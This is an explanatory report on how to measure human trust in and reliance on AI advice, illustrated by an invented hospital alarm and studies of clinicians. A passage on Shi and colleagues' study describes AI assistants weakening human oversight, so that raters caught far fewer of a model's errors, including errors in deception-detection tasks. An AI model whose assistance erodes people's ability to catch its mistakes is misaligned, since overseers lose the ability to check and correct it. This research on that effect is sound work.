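Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a single trust score or separate scores for trust and distrust better fit people's answers. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system did well and the other failed badly, with the car seeming not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot saying that the sky was brown. A single score fitted the ratings poorly by the usual statistical criteria. Two scores fitted clearly better, although they still missed one of the criteria. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but well short of the −1 that perfect opposites would produce. They therefore recommend using two scores.

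McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of statements but kept the single average. They note that the grouping may come from the wording, since one group is entirely negative and the other entirely positive. Scharowski and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation. Positive emotions correlated 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and the two correlations would be expected to be similar in size if trust and distrust were opposites. But their emotion questionnaire also consisted of positive and negative words, so wording could also explain that pattern. The dispute is unresolved, but a hospital can calculate both scores from the same answers.

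The scale also has smaller flaws. The statement about familiarity fits poorly, because a nurse can be familiar with an alarm that never works. In two studies by McGrath and colleagues, that statement's correlation with the total score was only 0.33 to 0.39, the weakest of the 12 statements. The words "deceptive" and "underhanded" don't suit a device like a heart monitor. Researchers often reword the statements to fit their own system, but they rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

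Twelve statements are also too many for a nurse to rate after every warning. McGrath and colleagues made a shorter version that keeps only the three statements about confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. People rate these from 1 to 7 as before, and the score is the average.

Two studies with 362 people in total tested the short scale. Participants read about a virtual assistant that had previously helped them choose a phone plan, then half received the long scale and half the short one. When the assistant had chosen badly, the average score was 3.5 on the long scale and 2.7 on the short one. When it had chosen well, the averages were 5.1 and 5.2. The short scale separates good systems from bad ones at least as well as the long one, but their scores aren't interchangeable. A hospital that switched from the long scale to the short one might record a drop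 in trust in a poor alarm even if only the questionnaire had changed.

The short scale contains no statement about integrity, yet scores still fell when the assistant had favoured companies that paid for a higher place on its list. A hospital cannot tell from a low score whether a nurse thinks the alarm makes mistakes or thinks management bought it to save on staff, so it needs a longer questionnaire to find out. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 guide to such instruments, describes one with 19 items that gives separate scores for, among other things, the system's reliability, the user's understanding of it and the intentions of its developers.

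McGrath and colleagues also found that scores on both scales predicted very well whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people answered both sets of questions about the same imaginary assistant within a few minutes and nobody had to act on anything. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour and want the scale tested against what people do.

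### Why a high score does not show calibration

We can't tell from a trust score of 5.5 out of 7 alone whether trust is too high or too low, because nobody knows what level of accuracy would justify that score. The experiments above show that people trust a system less when it performs badly, which is part of what Lee and See call resolution. But the experiments can't show whether trust fell far enough.

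Asking people whether their trust is calibrated does not reliably show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system each had chosen. They rated how well their trust matched the system's performance, and those who trusted their system more also tended to report better calibration. They may be right, but people who trust a system far too much would presumably give the same answers, since hardly anyone believes their own trust is misplaced. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and acknowledges that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration.

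It helps to ask for answers in a unit that the system's record also uses, so that the two can be compared. A score of 5.5 can't be compared with the record in this way. The 2021 guide describes a scale by Schaefer that asks what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. On the invented ward, only 14% of warnings are true under the original rule. If the nurses there expect 60% to be true, they overestimate the share of true warnings by 46 percentage points.

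People may not act on their trust even when it changes in the right direction. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. The clinicians read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right.

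On average, clinicians rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). These figures count 50 cases as rejections because no decision was recorded before a time limit expired. Without those cases, the figures are 52% and 13%. The gap between ratings and behaviour is more notable because one of the three trust questions asked how likely the clinician was to act on the recommendation.

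### First answer, advice, final answer

The experiment can't establish that these clinicians over-relied on the AI half the time, because Choudhury and colleagues showed the case and the recommendation together and have no record of what each clinician would have answered alone. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have given up her own answer for the AI's, or she may have reached the same wrong diagnosis by herself.

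The usual solution is a protocol called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor only recommends. On the invented ward, it might work like this:

1. A nurse looks at the record of a past patient and answers yes or no: will this patient deteriorate in the next 24 hours? The researchers know what happened, but she does not.
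2. The screen shows the alarm's answer.
3. The nurse gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first or different.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol with separate steps like these. Four showed the advice at once, and some of those four also used separate steps.

When people see the advice along with the question, researchers can't record their first answer without it, so they can't use measures based on people changing their minds. They can still count how often people accept wrong advice. They can also add a group that gets no advice, as in the experiments with film questions and reasoning puzzles described earlier. Comparing the groups shows how advice affects average accuracy, but if it corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, the comparison will show no effect.

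The protocol with separate steps also has a drawback, because it asks the nurse for an answer before she sees the advice, while a real alarm sounds without that step. Answering first makes her think about the patient, and she may then be reluctant to change her answer. Both effects could make her rely on the alarm less in the study than she would on a night shift. A hospital can check this by showing the advice at once for a random half of the cases and comparing how often nurses in each half give a wrong final answer after wrong advice.

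### Eight patterns and three ways to class them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them. The last column of the table shows how often each pattern occurred in an invented study of 200 yes-or-no cases on the ward.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Invented cases |
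|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 108 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 20 |
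| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 9 |

Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which does not take the first answer into account. Under this view, any right final answer counts as appropriate reliance. A wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if it was right.

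Another ten studies used the appropriateness view, which counts only the four patterns in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. In yes-or-no decisions, these are exactly the cases where the two disagree, so the person has to choose between them.

The remaining two studies used the dominance view, which comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues on how much power a technology has over its users. It gives each of the eight patterns a name and labels it beneficial or detrimental depending on whether the final answer was right. Some of the names are misleading. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for right advice, which is not over-reliance in the ordinary sense. It is therefore more reliable to compare studies by the patterns the researchers counted than by the names they used.

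The main disagreement concerns the last row, in which the nurse and the AI are both wrong and the nurse keeps her answer. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, but she made the mistake before she saw the advice and might have ignored the alarm. The appropriateness view excludes these cases because they contain no evidence that the advice influenced her. This avoids blaming the alarm for her own errors, but it also misses cases in which a nurse who was unsure of her wrong answer might have looked at the patient again if the alarm hadn't agreed with her.

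### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view and two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people kept the right answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

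- RAIR = corrected answers / (corrected answers + wrong answers kept) = 30/(30 + 20) = 60%
- RSR = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers abandoned) = 18/(18 + 12) = 60%

Ideally, RAIR and RSR are both 100%. Studies have to report them together because it is easy to get a perfect score on just one. A nurse who always follows the alarm has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a nurse who never follows it has the reverse.

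Suppose a nurse can't tell good advice from bad, and sides with the alarm in a random 70% of disagreements. Her RAIR will be about 70% and her RSR about 30%. Whatever the percentage, the two will add up to about 100%. A sum clearly above 100% is therefore a sign that people can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

On the invented ward, the sum is 120%. The nurses switched to the alarm's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the alarm was right and 40% (12 of 30) of those where it was wrong. It looks like they had some ability to tell when the alarm was right, but with only 80 disagreements the gap could be luck. Nurses with no such ability would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

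### What each measure leaves out

The nurses' first answers were right in 140 of the 200 invented cases (70%), and the alarm was right in 160 (80%).

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 157 of 200 right | 78.5% | Whether the right answers came from the nurse or the alarm |
| Agreement with the alarm | 159 of 200 | 79.5% | The 120 cases where they agreed before the nurse saw the advice |
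| Switching after disagreement | 42 of 80 | 52.5% | Whether the switch was for the better |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | 21 of 40 wrong recommendations | 52.5% | That in 9 of the 21 the nurse was wrong anyway |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | 22 of 160 right recommendations | 13.75% | That in 110 of the 160 she already agreed |
| RAIR | 30 of 50 | 60% | What happens when the alarm is wrong |
| RSR | 18 of 30 | 60% | What happens when the alarm is right |

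Final accuracy is what matters to patients. The alarm's advice raised the nurses' accuracy by 8.5 percentage points to 78.5%, slightly below what the alarm would have scored alone. Whether that is a good result depends on the best score the nurses and the alarm could have achieved together.

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are easier to misread. Nurses on this ward accepted wrong advice 21 times and rejected correct advice 22 times, yet the over-reliance rate is 52.5%, almost four times the under-reliance rate of 13.75%. The rates differ because the alarm is usually right, so the hospital divides the 21 errors by 40 cases of wrong advice and the 22 errors by 160 cases of correct advice. The higher over-reliance rate does not by itself show that the nurses accept too much advice.

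Researchers use different denominators for over-reliance and under-reliance, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given. Raees and Papangelis define both rates as shares of the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, and count a case as over-reliance only if the person gave up a right answer. By their definitions, over-reliance on the ward is 12 of 80, or 15%, and under-reliance is 22 of 80, or 27.5%. Under-reliance is now the bigger problem, although the nurses' answers are the same.

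RAIR and RSR avoid this confusion but use only 80 of the 200 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72% for RAIR and from about 42% to 75% for RSR. The uncertainty is actually greater, because each nurse answers many cases and her answers tend to resemble one another. RSR is even harder to estimate for an alarm that rarely errs, because the study will contain very few cases from which to calculate it.

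The two measures are also hard to compare between groups. An experienced nurse makes fewer initial mistakes than a beginner, and hers are probably about difficult patients or patients she is wrongly certain about. Her RAIR is calculated only from these cases, so it may be lower than a beginner's even if she would respond to the alarm more sensibly on the same cases.

None of the measures in the table distinguishes missed deteriorations from false alarms. In the 12 cases where a nurse gave up a right answer after wrong advice, she may have decided that a deteriorating patient was safe, which can be fatal, or that a safe patient was deteriorating, which usually leads only to an unnecessary bedside visit. The hospital should therefore tabulate the eight patterns separately for patients who deteriorated and those who didn't. If there are enough cases, it should also look at each nurse separately,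 because a pooled figure may not show that one nurse obeys the alarm and another ignores it.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from studies of people without expertise in the task. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, mostly recruited online. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) instead tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience.

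Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The doctor then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could move the slider again. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

Küper and colleagues published the counts for all eight patterns, so it is possible to calculate the traditional rates from their data as well.

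| Measure | Invented ward | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 70% | 64% |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 65% |
| RAIR | 60% | 10% (139 of 1,384) |
| RSR | 60% | 86% (487 of 569) |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | 52.5% | 56% (625 of 1,115) |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | 13.75% | 30% (1,251 of 4,237) |

The dermatologists hardly relied on the AI, although by the traditional measure they over-relied on it slightly more than the invented nurses did. In 543 of the 625 cases counted as over-reliance, the doctor's answer was already wrong before the AI gave any advice. The doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice in only 82 of 5,352 cases. The larger loss came from the 1,245 cases in which they kept a wrong answer despite right advice, but a hospital that saw only the 56% figure might warn its dermatologists against trusting the AI.

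RAIR and RSR add up to slightly less than 100% here. The doctors corrected 10% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, and gave up 14% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. Taken at face value, this means they were a little worse than chance at judging when to follow the advice.

The scoring probably explains much of this. An answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so an undecided doctor at 50 was always marked wrong. If the lesion is malignant, a doctor who drops from 65 to 58 after wrong advice goes from right to wrong, while one who rises from 30 to 55 after right advice moves much further but is still marked wrong. The same rule makes the AI look better than the doctors, because the researchers never placed its advice near the middle.

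Küper and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which suits answers on a scale:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who starts at 30, sees advice of 80 and ends at 40 has moved 10 of the 50 points towards the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.2. On average, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice, and slightly further when it was right than when it was wrong. Few of these small adjustments changed a diagnosis. Weight of advice measures how far people move but not whether they should have moved, and it is undefined when the first answer equals the advice.

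The dermatologists also filled in a five-item trust questionnaire. Those who reported more trust tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they followed more right advice and more wrong advice. The relationship was weak. Trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. For RAIR and RSR, the paper reports 24.1% and 21%, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. A hospital could therefore predict very little about how a doctor will respond to advice from that doctor's trust score, and a rise in the average score might mean that doctors are following more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

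### High agreement with little influence

Vendors and hospitals often report how frequently clinicians agree with an AI system. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this measure can be. They reanalysed four studies with more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians (the group sizes they list add up to 314). In each study, clinicians answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. Three of the studies simulated the AI, and the fourth, on spine X-rays, used a real model.

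| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Answers changed after advice | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 8% | 51% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 52% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI at least 71% of the time in every study, but outside the small X-ray study they changed no more than a tenth of their answers. They mostly agreed because they had already reached the same conclusion.

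The MRI study is the clearest example. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent and the questions were yes-or-no, both would be right in 0.79 × 0.80 of cases and both wrong in 0.21 × 0.20. They would then agree 67% of the time without the radiologists seeing the AI's answers, and the observed agreement was only slightly higher, at 71%.

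Campagner and colleagues also measure what they call self-anchoring bias, which compares how often people whose first answer was wrong reject correct advice with how often they accept it. The measure is the ratio of the odds of the two patterns, so a value of 1 means that both are equally common. It was 6.9 for the MRI readers, who kept a wrong answer far more often than they let the AI correct it. The same formula gives 0.6 for the invented nurses and about 11 for Küper's dermatologists. Campagner and colleagues estimate that the AI still prevented one error for every 19 decisions by the MRI readers, compared with one for every five by the ECG readers, who were right only 56% of the time unaided and so had more to gain.

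Their figure for appropriate reliance needs more caution because it depends on confidence as well as answers. It counts the cases in which people corrected a wrong answer or resisted wrong advice. When the person and the AI were both right, the case counts only if the person became more confident afterwards, and when both were wrong throughout, only if the person became less confident. Including confidence is reasonable because advice can influence people without changing their answer. But a radiologist who starts at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident, so a good decision counts as a failure. On the invented ward, this measure could be anywhere from 24.5% to 83%, depending only on how the nurses' confidence changed. The 28% for the MRI readers may therefore partly reflect how confident they were at the start.

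Some of the MRI results are also hard to reconcile. Campagner and colleagues measure influence as the change in agreement with the AI, corrected for chance. They report zero influence overall but a small positive influence in every subgroup of MRI readers. The simple counts are more dependable. A hospital that wants to know whether an alarm affects its nurses' decisions should count how many decisions changed after the alarm and how many of those changes were improvements.

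## Judging whether the measured reliance is good enough

On the invented ward, the nurses and the alarm first disagreed in 80 of the 200 cases, and the nurses ended with the right answer in 48 of those 80. To judge whether they used the alarm well, the hospital needs a benchmark, which is the best score anyone could have achieved with the information the nurses had. A score of 48 is disappointing if the benchmark is 60, but excellent if it is 49.

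### What to compare the nurses with

| How the nurses might settle the 80 disagreements | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Keep their own first answer every time | 30 |
| Follow the alarm in a random 52.5% of cases | 40.5 |
| What they did (follow the alarm in 42 cases) | 48 |
| Follow the alarm every time | 50 |
| Choose perfectly every time | 80 |

The random score is 0.525 × 50 + 0.475 × 30 = 40.5. This is what the nurses would have scored if they had followed the alarm just as often but with no idea when it was right. They beat it by 7.5 answers, which is the same weak sign of judgment as a RAIR and RSR that add up to more than 100%.

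The comparison with 50 shows that the nurses' choices did not improve on the alarm's own accuracy. A difference of two answers out of 80 is too small to conclude that those choices reduced accuracy.

The maximum score of 80 is achievable only with hindsight. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibrated trust as the reward a team lost compared with the best possible choices. On these 80 cases, the loss would be 32 answers. This is a harsh way to score trust because it penalizes the nurses for cases in which nothing they could see showed who was right.

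### Following too seldom, or following the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a fairer upper limit. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and picks the answer more likely to be right. This decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher, and is 50 on the ward. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add.

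In this framework, reliance is the rate at which people follow the AI when the two disagree, and over-reliance is a rate above the rational decision-maker's. A nurse who follows wrong advice has not over-relied if following it was a reasonable choice given what she knew. Guo and colleagues adopted this definition because the usual one produces contradictions. A human-AI team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers often find that most of the team's errors come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

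The framework also splits the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as the participants did.

The nurses followed the alarm 42 times. With hindsight, the best result would be for all 42 to be cases where the alarm was right. Adding the 30 cases where the nurse was right to begin with gives 72 right answers. By this measure, the nurses lost 8 right answers (80 − 72) by following the alarm too seldom and 24 (72 − 48) by following it in the wrong cases.

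A realistic benchmark can reverse that diagnosis. Suppose the only useful clue in the records is whether the patient was in bed or walking around:

| Patient | Disagreements | Alarm right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bed | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Walking | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The best rule is to follow the alarm for patients in bed and the nurse for patients who are walking, which gets 45 + 15 = 60 right. Someone who knew this but followed the alarm only 42 times would follow it all 42 times for patients in bed and expect to get 42 × 0.75 + 18 × 0.25 + 15 = 51 right. By this standard, the nurses fell 12 answers short, 9 because they followed the alarm too rarely and 3 because they followed it in the wrong cases. A hospital that trusted the hindsight version would train its nurses to spot bad warnings, when it mostly needed to tell them how good the alarm is.

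Real nurses know more than whether a patient is in bed, so 60 is probably too low. Adding age, temperature and time of day would raise the figure, but with enough details every case becomes unique and the calculation again relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both an upper and a lower bound.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even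 a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well. That experiment could hardly have shown a team outperforming the AI alone, however well people used it.

When people follow an AI's advice more often, the change can easily be mistaken for better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Between two of these, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. They would have scored 75% by agreeing every time.

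### When a miss costs more than a false call

All these scores treat a missed deterioration and an unnecessary call to a doctor as equally bad. Suppose that 35 of the 80 patients in the disagreements deteriorated, and that a miss is as bad as ten false calls. The errors might then fall like this:

| Policy | Right answers | Misses | False calls | Cost, in false calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the nurse's first answer | 30 | 20 | 30 | 230 |
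| Always follow the alarm | 50 | 15 | 15 | 165 |
| What the nurses did | 48 | 6 | 26 | 86 |
| Call whenever either one predicts deterioration | 35 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The nurses now do much better than the alarm, despite having fewer right answers. Calling a doctor in every disagreement does the least harm overall, although most of those calls are false. It remains the best policy as long as a miss counts as worse than about 3.2 false calls.

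The calculation assumes that the forty-fifth false call does no more harm than the first, but alarm fatigue may make later calls more harmful. Somebody also has to choose the figure of ten, and the nurses need to know it. A researcher who scores nurses on accuracy alone will mark down one who sensibly calls when in doubt.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The nurses with the alarm did better than the nurses alone but no better than the alarm alone, which is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

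Teams did better than their stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team was 69% accurate, worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the team was 90% accurate, better than either alone. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

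Their benchmark is slightly too high, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. It may also be the wrong benchmark for a hospital that would never let an alarm decide alone. If the hospital is choosing between nurses with the alarm and nurses without it, the relevant figure is the nurses' gain of 8.5 percentage points, which makes the alarm worth having.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, they again found that teams beat people working alone by 0.53 but did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. Teams did better where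 the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition. Teams came out 0.12 ahead of the better member with feedback and 0.17 behind without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence is only suggestive. But telling nurses what happened to patients after they disagreed with the alarm would take little effort, and a hospital could try it on half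 its wards.

### How an average can hide lost corrections

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while people stop catching the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study led by Sampura Research with co-authors from Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans, detecting deception by AI systems and checking facts. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters.

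These small committees were right 62.5% of the time without help. They scored 61.7% with an assistant that listed up to three possible answers with short reasons, and 64.5% with one that split the question into parts and filled in most of them. Judged by these figures alone, the assistants made little difference.

Shi and colleagues then separated the questions that the AI model got right by itself from those it got wrong. Converted to 1,000 questions, their percentages for the first assistant look like this:

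| Questions | Committee right, no assistant | Committee right, with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 653 that the model alone got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that the model alone got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

If the human's purpose is to check the AI, both assistants weakened that check. With the first, the committees gained 48 right answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, and the share of the model's errors that they caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With the second, that share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose.

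The details suggest why. When the first assistant's top answer was wrong but its list also included a correct one, raters seldom picked the correct one. On a set of questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time, although the list was randomly ordered and did not show which answer the model preferred. The second assistant was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one dataset it filled in 96% of them.

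The study does not prove that the assistants caused the drop, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions separately and cannot show that they assigned raters at random. Also, "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave by itself, which was not always the advice on the screen. On two datasets, for example, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted. Still, the drop was large with both assistants, and it matches what happened to the mammography readers and puzzle solvers in earlier experiments.

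### When people and AI make the same mistakes

A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. Shi and colleagues express this in a formula:

Share of questions where only the person is right = P(person right) × P(AI wrong) − *C*

Here *C* is how much more often the two are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. Without an assistant, if errors had been independent, only the committee would have been right on 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%, of questions. The actual share was 12.7%, so *C* was 9 percentage points. With the first assistant, *C* was about 14 points.

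The invented ward is a favorable case because its nurses and alarm err almost independently. Nurses who always chose correctly between their own judgment and the alarm's would get 190 of the 200 cases right. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of unaided people and those of the models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. With that correlation and the same accuracy for the nurses and the alarm, only the nurse would be right in about 13 cases instead of 30, and perfect choices would get about 173 cases right. The hospital should therefore calculate this maximum before it blames anyone for falling short of it.

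People were still a better check on a model than another model was, since the two AI models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. But the researchers found this difference hard to exploit. They tried choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each configuration afterward, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

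### Whether participants could have known what to do

It is unfair to call a decision bad if the person had no way of working out the good one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments on AI advice judge participants this way. Their main example is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late.

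If the chance of a delay is *p*, booking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* on average, and refusing is worth 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*). Booking is the better choice only if *p* is below about 36%. Someone who refuses a flight with a 40% chance of delay has decided well, even if the flight leaves on time. But participants can work this out only if they know the payoffs and can estimate *p*.

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. In 25, researchers also judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. The sample is a few years old, so practice may have improved.

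The other studies are still useful. A randomised experiment among them can show that advice raised or lowered accuracy, but not that people were biased or irrational. Similarly, before the hospital concludes that its nurses rely on the alarm badly, it should tell them how often the alarm is right, how common deterioration is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Researchers also need to know the right answers to measure over-reliance accurately. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports over-reliance of 15.6% among 51 people labelling medical images when the researchers used the dataset's original labels, and 7.8% when they used an independent radiologist's judgment and kept only the 27 unambiguous images out of 50. Part of the drop comes from leaving out the hard images, but some of the advice that people accepted may have been right even though the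 original labels counted it as wrong.

### When the problem has no fixed answer

Benk and Sokol think that for many decisions, a better answer key would not help. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible outcomes and could in principle learn how likely each one is. In a large-world problem they can't, and they may not yet know what they want. Leonard Savage, who founded the theory that Guo and colleagues build on, thought it ridiculous to apply that theory to large-world problems.

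Advice can also change the goals by which people judge it. After asking a language model whether to have an operation, a patient may care more about recovery time than before. If the advice then looks good by that standard, it is hard to tell whether the patient's trust was well calibrated or the advice changed the standard.

Benk and Sokol propose that AI help people at three levels: choosing between options, deciding how to choose, and working out what the goals and options are. Calibrated trust mainly concerns whether to hand the choice over, which is only one strategy. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to lift or turned back. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only because it starts after someone has defined the problem. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' finding that experiments are underspecified, but object to the remedy because requiring a fully specified problem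 excludes the decisions that matter most.

Defenders reasonably reply that Hullman and colleagues never claimed their framework fits every decision. Researchers who want to learn what people value can describe their behaviour without grading it, and those who want to grade it by another standard should defend that standard just as rigorously. Using a rational benchmark also does not imply that people are rational.

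Benk and Sokol concede that it is hard to judge a decision by its process instead of its outcome, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also offer no way to score a process, so a hospital that dropped benchmarks on their advice would have nothing to replace them with. But they are right that a benchmark for one question is easily mistaken for a benchmark for the whole decision. The hospital can score its nurses on how well they predict deterioration, but a nurse who overrules a correct warning because a dying patient has asked for peace has not under-relied on the alarm.

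## Showing users how confident the system is

The nurses on the invented ward disagreed with the alarm in 80 cases and had few clues about when it was right. Showing the model's confidence next to each answer would let a nurse accept a 95% answer and double-check a 60% one. This helps only if the numbers are accurate and nurses use them sensibly.

### How to check a model's confidence

The usual check is to group past answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the alarm gave one of three confidence levels with each of its 200 answers, 160 of which were right:

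| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 7.5 points |

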